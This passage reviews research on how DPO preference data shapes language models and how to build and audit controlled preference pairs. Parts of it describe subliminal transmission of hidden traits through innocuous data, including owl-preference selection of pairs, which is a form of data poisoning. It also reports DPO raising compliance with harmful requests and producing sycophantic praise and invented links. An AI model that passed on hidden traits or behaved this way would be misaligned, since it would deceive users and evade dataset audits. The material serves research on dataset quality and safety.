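Ordinary preference data contains many cues a model could learn from. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues examined which ones preference training uses. They left Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B unchanged and trained only a small adapter that steers SAE features, using UltraFeedback and a method related to DPO. A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions into style features, such as punctuation and list formatting, and alignment features, such as ethics, safety and honesty.

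Relative to the unmodified models, the adapter raised the share of active features that concern style by 155% on the 2B model and 256% on the 9B model. It lowered the share that concern alignment by 44% and 54%. To find out which changes helped, the researchers switched off the adapter's control over each group and measured the loss again:

| Condition | 2B loss | 9B loss |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
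| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Control over style accounted for more than half of the improvement on the 2B model and about a fifth on the 9B model. Control over alignment features mattered much less on both.

The researchers also trained new adapters that could not use style features. On the 9B model, the loss fell to 2.62, almost as low as before, so other information in the pairs could separate the responses nearly as well. On the 2B model, the loss fell only to 3.90, yet the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose from 56.1 to 60.1.

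These adapters are a poor stand-in for a usable model. On the 9B model, the full adapter lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.7% to 0.2% and the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 75.7 to 0. The sorting of features also agreed only moderately with people's judgments. The experiment is good evidence that style is an effective way to lower the loss on UltraFeedback, but weaker evidence about what ordinary DPO learns from that dataset.

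### Does the chosen response matter more than the contrast?

Pan and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected response contributes more. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and used UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each, ranked by a reward model. When the chosen response was always the best of the five, varying the quality of the rejected one only moved the AlpacaEval score between 33.6 and 36.5. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

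Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so further tests varied the two factors separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses stayed the same. The paper also shows that DPO approximately reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the rejected responses come from the model's current output. In practice the two methods gave similar scores, 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for fine-tuning.

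Controlling the rejected response may still be worth the effort, because its other attributes may matter a great deal even if its quality matters little. These tests measure general ability, but someone who wants to teach one attribute needs the rejected response to match the chosen one in everything else. In the experiment with headings, chosen responses with three headings led to either a huge increase or almost no change, depending on how many headings the rejected ones had.

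Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered less than Pan and colleagues did. In their experiments, it stopped mattering much once it matched the quality of the model being trained. The two studies used the same starting model, so the disagreement is real, but they emphasised different tests. Pan and colleagues report large gains on AlpacaEval and smaller changes in knowledge and mathematics scores. Even the narrowest quality gaps they tested between chosen and rejected responses may also have been wide enough that widening them further brought little benefit.

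#### Another reading of the ICON² comparison

If the quality of the chosen responses matters most, steering may have beaten opposing prompts because it produced better chosen responses, rather than because it controlled the differences more finely. The rejected responses were also probably close to the model's ordinary output, and in that case DPO resembles fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Steering raised the mean reward of the chosen responses only slightly, so there was little improvement to copy. A model also doesn't seem to benefit from copying its own ordinary answers. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers, its benchmark average fell from 63.9 to 62.7. When they trained it with DPO to prefer the same answers over those of a 3B model, the average rose to 64.3. Llama3-8B in the ICON² test had much more room to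 improve, so the comparison is only rough. Fine-tuning it on the steered chosen responses alone would show how much the rejected ones contributed.

### How large should the difference be?

Studies of this question measure the difference between responses as a gap in judged quality, a gap in the scores computed from a DPO-trained model, or the distance between the two texts.

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's benchmark scores rose with the rating gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Choosing the 72B model's responses over those of the 14B or 32B model made the trained model worse, even though the gap was positive, and the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers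 suspect that DPO was pushing the model away from responses that were much better than its own.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap, measured as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. They scored each response by how much more probable it was under a model already trained with DPO than under an earlier checkpoint of that model. On four datasets, training on these pairs gave length-corrected AlpacaEval scores 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%. It also gave higher scores than training on the full dataset in three cases and almost the same score in the fourth.

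They argue that pairs with small gaps produce larger training gradients. That doesn't quite explain the result, because they measured the gap with a different model from the one they trained. The model they trained starts with a margin of zero on every pair. Their ranking also puts negative gaps first, so it favours pairs that the scoring model orders wrongly. Two very different responses can also have the same score, so a small gap doesn't mean the texts are similar.

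Huang and Goyal measured the texts themselves. Their score for a pair is

$$
\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}
$$

where $r$ is the reward gap, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. If two pairs both have $r = 1$ and $p = 20$, but one needs 100 edits and the other 400, their scores are about 0.0019 and 0.0005. Across datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. More edits went with less improvement (−0.51).

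This supports making pairs with few incidental differences. But DCRM counts any difference that the reward model scores higher as a wanted one, so a pair could score well because of a difference in formatting.

#### When the responses are too similar

Very similar responses can cause another problem, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, but the chosen response becomes less probable and the probability shifts to other responses. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became much more likely.

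A small example shows how this can happen. A model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that token. Suppose these vectors are $(2, 1)$ for "No", $(3, 0)$ for "Never" and $(-2, 1)$ for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the activation along the difference between their vectors, $(-1, 1)$. One step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains most. The subtraction mostly removes the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, so training on the pair does nothing to preserve it.

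The same thing happened with full responses. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar hidden activations in the model prevented the drop.

Training on a pair that differs in only one attribute can still change other attributes of the model, because whatever the two responses share cancels out of the comparison and only the link to the reference model constrains it. Adding incidental differences isn't the remedy, since two responses can be identical in length, tone and content and still differ clearly in the target attribute. The risk of unintended changes is greater when the difference in the target attribute is very small, as it may be with gentle steering. Chen and colleagues don't report whether their chosen responses became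 less probable during training.

### Traits that a reader can't see

A model can learn from differences that are not visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025, in an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes took on the trait and named cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them.

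This effect, called subliminal learning, is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as they do in ICON². It doesn't occur in every model, and researchers disagree about its cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. A July 2026 reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that it occurs with matrices of every size, given enough data and the right learning rate.

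Ordinary preference pairs can carry hidden traits too. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) developed a way to select existing pairs whose labels match what a model prefers under a particular system prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses this method with the prompt "You really love owls." to select pairs from sources such as Stack Exchange, then trains students on them with DPO. Nobody writes anything about owls for these datasets. Lecture notes from MIT attribute the effect to many weak correlations adding up. In the July reply, transfer from pairs selected this way grew with the size of the LoRA matrices, so larger matrices don't protect against it.

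Text written under a prompt also retains much information about that prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) proved that, with unlimited data, no other system prompt fits the responses as well as the one that produced them. Their method searches for a prompt that fits a dataset and has the model put that prompt into words. It named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences. It also worked on selected preference pairs and, less reliably, on data from steered teachers.

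*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on a steered teacher's output always learned the teacher's steering vector, even when they didn't visibly show the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the change in the student resembled the vector most at the layer where the teacher had been steered. When the researchers trained only a steering vector on data from a prompted teacher, the vector did not pass on the trait. One can therefore tell from the data whether a prompt or a vector produced it.

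These steering experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, not preference pairs, but they suggest another possible explanation for ICON². ICON² adds a vector to generate the chosen responses and subtracts it to generate the rejected ones, so DPO may teach the model to imitate the vector itself. The model would then also acquire side effects of the vector that are too faint to notice in the responses.

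*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this idea. In a 7B model, DPO shifted the final activations for different prompts in almost the same direction, and subtracting the average shift nearly restored the original behaviour. The paper's mathematical argument treats each response as a single token, so it doesn't prove that DPO always works this way. Comparing the activations of a model trained on ICON² data with the original steering vectors would be a more direct test.

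Checking the visible content can't rule out hidden transmission. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned traits from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, even after strict filtering. The effect was strong for two of the five traits, weak for two and absent for one. If both responses come from the same model under the same prompt, the generation method doesn't leave a trace in only one of them. But choosing between them can still introduce a hidden trait, as happened in the owl experiment.

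## How can a controlled preference dataset be built and checked?

No one seems to have published and tested a complete method for making preference pairs that differ in a single attribute. The procedure below is inferred from evidence on prompting, activation steering and DPO. Each step addresses a problem seen in at least one experiment, but nobody has tried the steps together.

1. Choose one target attribute, decide how far apart the two responses should be on it, and list the attributes that should stay the same. Find a way to score each of them, by counting where possible, since a judge model can confuse one trait with another.
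2. Take a few hundred instructions of the kind the dataset will contain. Write trial pairs for them with opposing prompts in several wordings, and with activation steering at several strengths.
3. Compare only settings that produce about the same difference in the target attribute.
4. For each attribute that should stay the same, calculate how often the chosen response has more of it. The result should be close to 50%. Then look for differences that aren't on the list.
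5. Generate the full dataset with the better setting, and drop pairs until the unwanted differences no longer predict the label.
6. Train a small model on the remaining pairs. Compare its answers before and after training, including on attributes that played no part in selecting the pairs.

Step 4 uses the share of pairs because an average can hide a cue. If the chosen response is five words longer in 95% of pairs, the average difference looks small, but always picking the longer response would match the label at least 95% of the time.

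### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model to be more candid when people ask for feedback on their work, without giving longer or less polite answers. The numbers in this example are invented. A judge scores candour and politeness from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a candour gap of 0.3. The developer generates 300 trial pairs at each setting.

| Setting | Average candour gap | Chosen response is longer | Chosen response is politer |
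|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, mild wording | 0.16 | 45% | 40% |
| Prompts, moderate wording | 0.31 | 38% | 22% |
| Prompts, strong wording | 0.55 | 30% | 8% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.14 | 55% | 45% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.29 | 66% | 36% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.47 | 81% | 27% |

Steering at strength 0.5 has the smallest side effects, but it barely changes candour. Only the moderate prompts and steering at strength 1 come close to the intended gap. Of these, the prompts mainly make the chosen response less polite, while steering makes it both longer and less polite, but by smaller amounts. With 300 pairs, a share near 50% has a sampling error of about 3 points, so sampling error doesn't explain these imbalances.

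The developer picks steering because more pairs will survive balancing, and generates 10,000 pairs:

| The chosen response is | Pairs | Average candour gap |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and politer | 2,200 | 0.31 |
| Longer and less polite | 4,400 | 0.34 |
| Shorter and politer | 1,400 | 0.19 |
| Shorter and less polite | 2,000 | 0.23 |

Keeping 1,400 pairs from each group would leave 5,600 pairs in which neither length nor politeness predicts the label. But the candour gap would still be larger when the chosen response is longer, the kind of leakage Moya and colleagues warn about. The developer therefore keeps only pairs with a candour gap between 0.2 and 0.3, and makes sure that the average difference in word count is about the same whether the chosen response is longer or shorter. This leaves 800 pairs in each group, or 3,200 in total.

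The developer then trains one small model on these pairs and another on 3,200 pairs drawn at random from the original 10,000.

| Measure | Before training | Random pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Words per answer | 210 | 290 | 214 |
| Politeness | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Suggestions per answer | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Reward accuracy, ordinary pairs | – | 83% | 74% |
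| Reward accuracy, candid response shorter and politer | – | 52% | 72% |

Balancing removed most of the change in length and politeness, with a small loss of candour. The lower reward accuracy on ordinary pairs is a good sign here, because the model trained on random pairs does little better than guessing when the usual cues favour the wrong response. But suggestions, which the developer hadn't thought to balance, nearly doubled, so the developer will balance them in the next round.

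### Finding differences that nobody listed

SAEs can help find such differences before training. Movva and colleagues look for the differences a dataset contains, and then for those that predict its labels:

1. They convert each response into an embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They train an SAE on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
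3. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs that activate it strongly and describes what separates the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if its judgments don't track the activations.
4. They fit a logistic regression for each remaining feature:

$$
\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)
$$

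Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between responses A and B, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The researchers rescale $z_j$ to a standard deviation of 1. If $\beta_j = 0.4$, raising $z_j$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A is the chosen response by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The reasons annotators wrote down matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features.

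In LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers, refusing had the strongest effect, lowering a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. The other answer was often unsafe. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on those pairs might learn to avoid sustainability even where it is relevant.

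In a dataset made to teach candour, only features that describe candour should predict the label, and any other feature that predicts it is a likely side effect. A check for length effects should leave $\ell$ out of the regression, because including it hides them. A feature's correlation with the label doesn't show that the feature caused it. A more serious limitation is that text embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, so pairs about accuracy need a separate check. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions for this reason.

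#### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead apply an SAE to the activations of the model that will train on the pairs. They group features that tend to be active together and measure how much more active each group is in the chosen response than in the rejected one. To find effects specific to one kind of prompt, they compute

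$$
\text{score} = \text{average difference for those prompts} - \text{average difference for all other prompts}
$$

If refusal features are 0.3 more active in chosen responses to unsafe prompts and 0.1 less active in chosen responses to other prompts, the score is 0.4.

The researchers tested both kinds of prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They predicted how DPO would change each group of features, then compared the model's responses before and after training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in changes across the whole dataset, but 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular prompts. The test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures may not hold for other kinds of instruction.

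The subtraction in the score removes any difference common to the whole dataset. This helps isolate local problems, but a vector that made every chosen response more elaborate would get a score near zero. Someone auditing steered pairs should therefore look at the plain averages too.

Prompt-specific problems are easy to miss in ordinary tests. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of its own research, scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed after DPO on Dolci, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. It also added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. Groups of prompts like these often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 pairs.

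### Rewriting one response instead of writing two

Opposing prompts and activation steering both produce two separately written responses. A third option is to write one response normally and change as little of it as possible to make the other.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested a method called CLAIR, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo revised it to make the chosen one. To separate the effect of revising from that of using a stronger model, they also made pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. For a third dataset, Llama wrote both responses and GPT-4 Turbo judged which was better. All three datasets used the same 32,000 prompts.

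They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with APO-zero, a loss that, unlike DPO, raises the chosen response's probability directly:

$$
L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta(y_w)) + \sigma(\beta\Delta(y_l))
$$

The table shows how many points each model gained on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Word overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses, as a percentage of those that appear in either.

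| Pairs | Word overlap | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised by GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Written from scratch by GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| Two Llama responses, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |

Revision was much better than writing from scratch in all four comparisons, even though the same two models wrote the responses, which is good evidence that keeping the shared text helps. The advantage over judged pairs is less certain because it appears only with APO-zero, and each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the same test. With DPO, the judged pairs did better on both versions. Likelihood displacement, which is more common when responses are similar, may explain why revised pairs benefited so much from APO-zero.

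The CLAIR revisions weren't very minimal. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say CLAIR has the best contrast by a wide margin, but the word overlap in its pairs is only slightly higher than that of two independent Llama responses. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the pairs had no single target attribute. After DPO on the revised pairs, answers grew by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

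#### Rewriting twice

Even a careful rewrite changes more than the requested attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever they asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of the corrections. To avoid this, they rewrite the text to change the attribute, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, since GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both.

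They tested this on film reviews with an attribute that shouldn't matter to a reward model, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of those reviews scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across the whole set, the estimate from single rewrites grew less accurate as they added typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

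Reber and colleagues designed the method to measure reward models, but the two rewrites can also serve as a preference pair. Making both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

Rewriting twice only corrects for changes that don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o shortens a text when making it more candid and lengthens it when making it less candid, the length difference remains. The most troublesome side effects often depend on direction in this way. The correction also applies only to averages, so individual pairs can still differ in other ways.

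#### Counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to isolate five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They then had people, reward models and language model judges compare the responses. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. The judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer judges may do better, but anyone using a judge to check candour or politeness should first test it on pairs like these.

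The researchers then tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response showed a given trait, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and fine-tuned the reward models on the resulting pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

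The reward models had not over-favoured lists or sycophancy to begin with, and the new pairs always put the trait in the rejected response. Such pairs train a model to avoid the trait rather than ignore it. Ties or balanced pairs are a better match for an attribute that should stay the same.

### Repairing a finished dataset

When a problem is confined to identifiable pairs, changing their labels can work well. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and swapped the labels on 1,000 of them. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, up from 8.9%. Its other scores didn't change significantly.

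Filtering by a general reward model is less precise. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public DPO datasets with a reward model that had not been used to make them. In four of the five, its ranking matched the label in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The exception contained only code, where errors are easier to recognise.

They combined the datasets into UltraMix, keeping pairs with well-written prompts and labels that the reward model supported. The first version had 170,000 pairs and on average slightly beat TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. But it did worse on instruction following and code, because the filters had removed many useful examples, including requests for information. After they restored 20,000 selected pairs, the average benchmark score was 56.0 for a Llama model and 62.1 for a Qwen model, compared with 54.0 and 59.6 for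 TuluDPO. The final version was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models tested.

This recipe improves general quality but may not keep the difference between the two responses controlled. Filtering with a reward model that gives higher scores to long or elaborate answers will discard pairs in which the chosen response is short, which could bring back the imbalance that the developer removed. The first UltraMix also shows that a filter can change which instructions remain, and Djuhera and colleagues found that no single filter was enough. In the candour example, the developer should check that the 3,200 remaining pairs still cover the same kinds of feedback as the original 10,000.

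### Correcting for a side effect during training

If an unwanted difference remains in the pairs, a developer can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to do this:

- Data filtering removes pairs, or single tokens, that carry the unwanted attribute.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the attribute during training. The developer removes the instruction afterwards.
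- Activation steering pushes the model toward the attribute during training, so that less of it is left to learn.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the attribute from the reward.

Let $s(y)$ be the attribute's score in response $y$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. Subtracting $\lambda s(y)$ from the reward and repeating the derivation of DPO gives

$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)] + \lambda[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)
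$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the chosen response scores 2 points higher on the unwanted attribute. The new term adds 1 to the margin, so at the start of training the pair's weight is $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27, instead of 0.5. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the weight is about 0.73. Pairs that contradict the side effect therefore get more weight, much as they do with balancing, but no pairs are discarded.

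In a first test, the researchers planted traits such as formality, cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the training data. Goblins then appeared in about half of the model's answers to benchmark questions. All four remedies could greatly reduce a planted trait. Removing tokens worked less well for broad traits, such as formality, that aren't tied to particular words.

Real side effects were harder to remove. Attempts to suppress one kind of formatting, such as bold text, tables or emojis, usually suppressed the others as well. Scores based on SAE features were more selective, but they removed less of the formatting they targeted. The same problem would arise if candour were the target attribute. If a score for rudeness also rises when an answer is candid, subtracting that score removes some of the candour too.

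DPO on public preference data had also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Activation steering worked poorly when applied to the chosen responses, and models trained this way became less responsive to the refusal vector. Steering the rejected responses worked better.

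Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including physics sycophancy and invented links, only invented links showed a statistically significant reduction under the best remedy. Goodfire, which sells a tool based on this research, proposes targeted rewriting of the data as a next step. If the developer can still regenerate the pairs, it is usually better to remove a side effect from them than to rely on a correction during training.

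### Practical limits

Activation steering requires access to a model's weights, or at least to its activations while it writes. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface rarely provide either, so a developer who wants such a model to write the pairs has to use prompts or rewriting. Someone training an open model with DPO already has its weights and can steer it, but that model may write worse responses than a stronger closed model would. The audit by Bhalla and colleagues also requires access to weights or activations, as well as an SAE for the model, while the audit by Movva and colleagues needs only the text of the responses.

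Balancing works for only a few attributes. Two attributes divide the pairs into four groups, but ten divide them into 1,024, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs would average fewer than ten per group. With many attributes, it makes more sense to balance the two or three that best predict the label and use reward shaping for the rest.

Noisy scores also limit how well pairs can be matched. In the candour example, pairs with a shorter chosen response had an average candour gap of about 0.21, so many of them scored above 0.25 partly by luck. If the judge scored the matched pairs again, the average gap for these pairs would probably fall, while the average for pairs with a longer chosen response would probably rise. Some of the leakage would therefore remain after matching. A second judge that wasn't used to select the pairs can measure how much is left.
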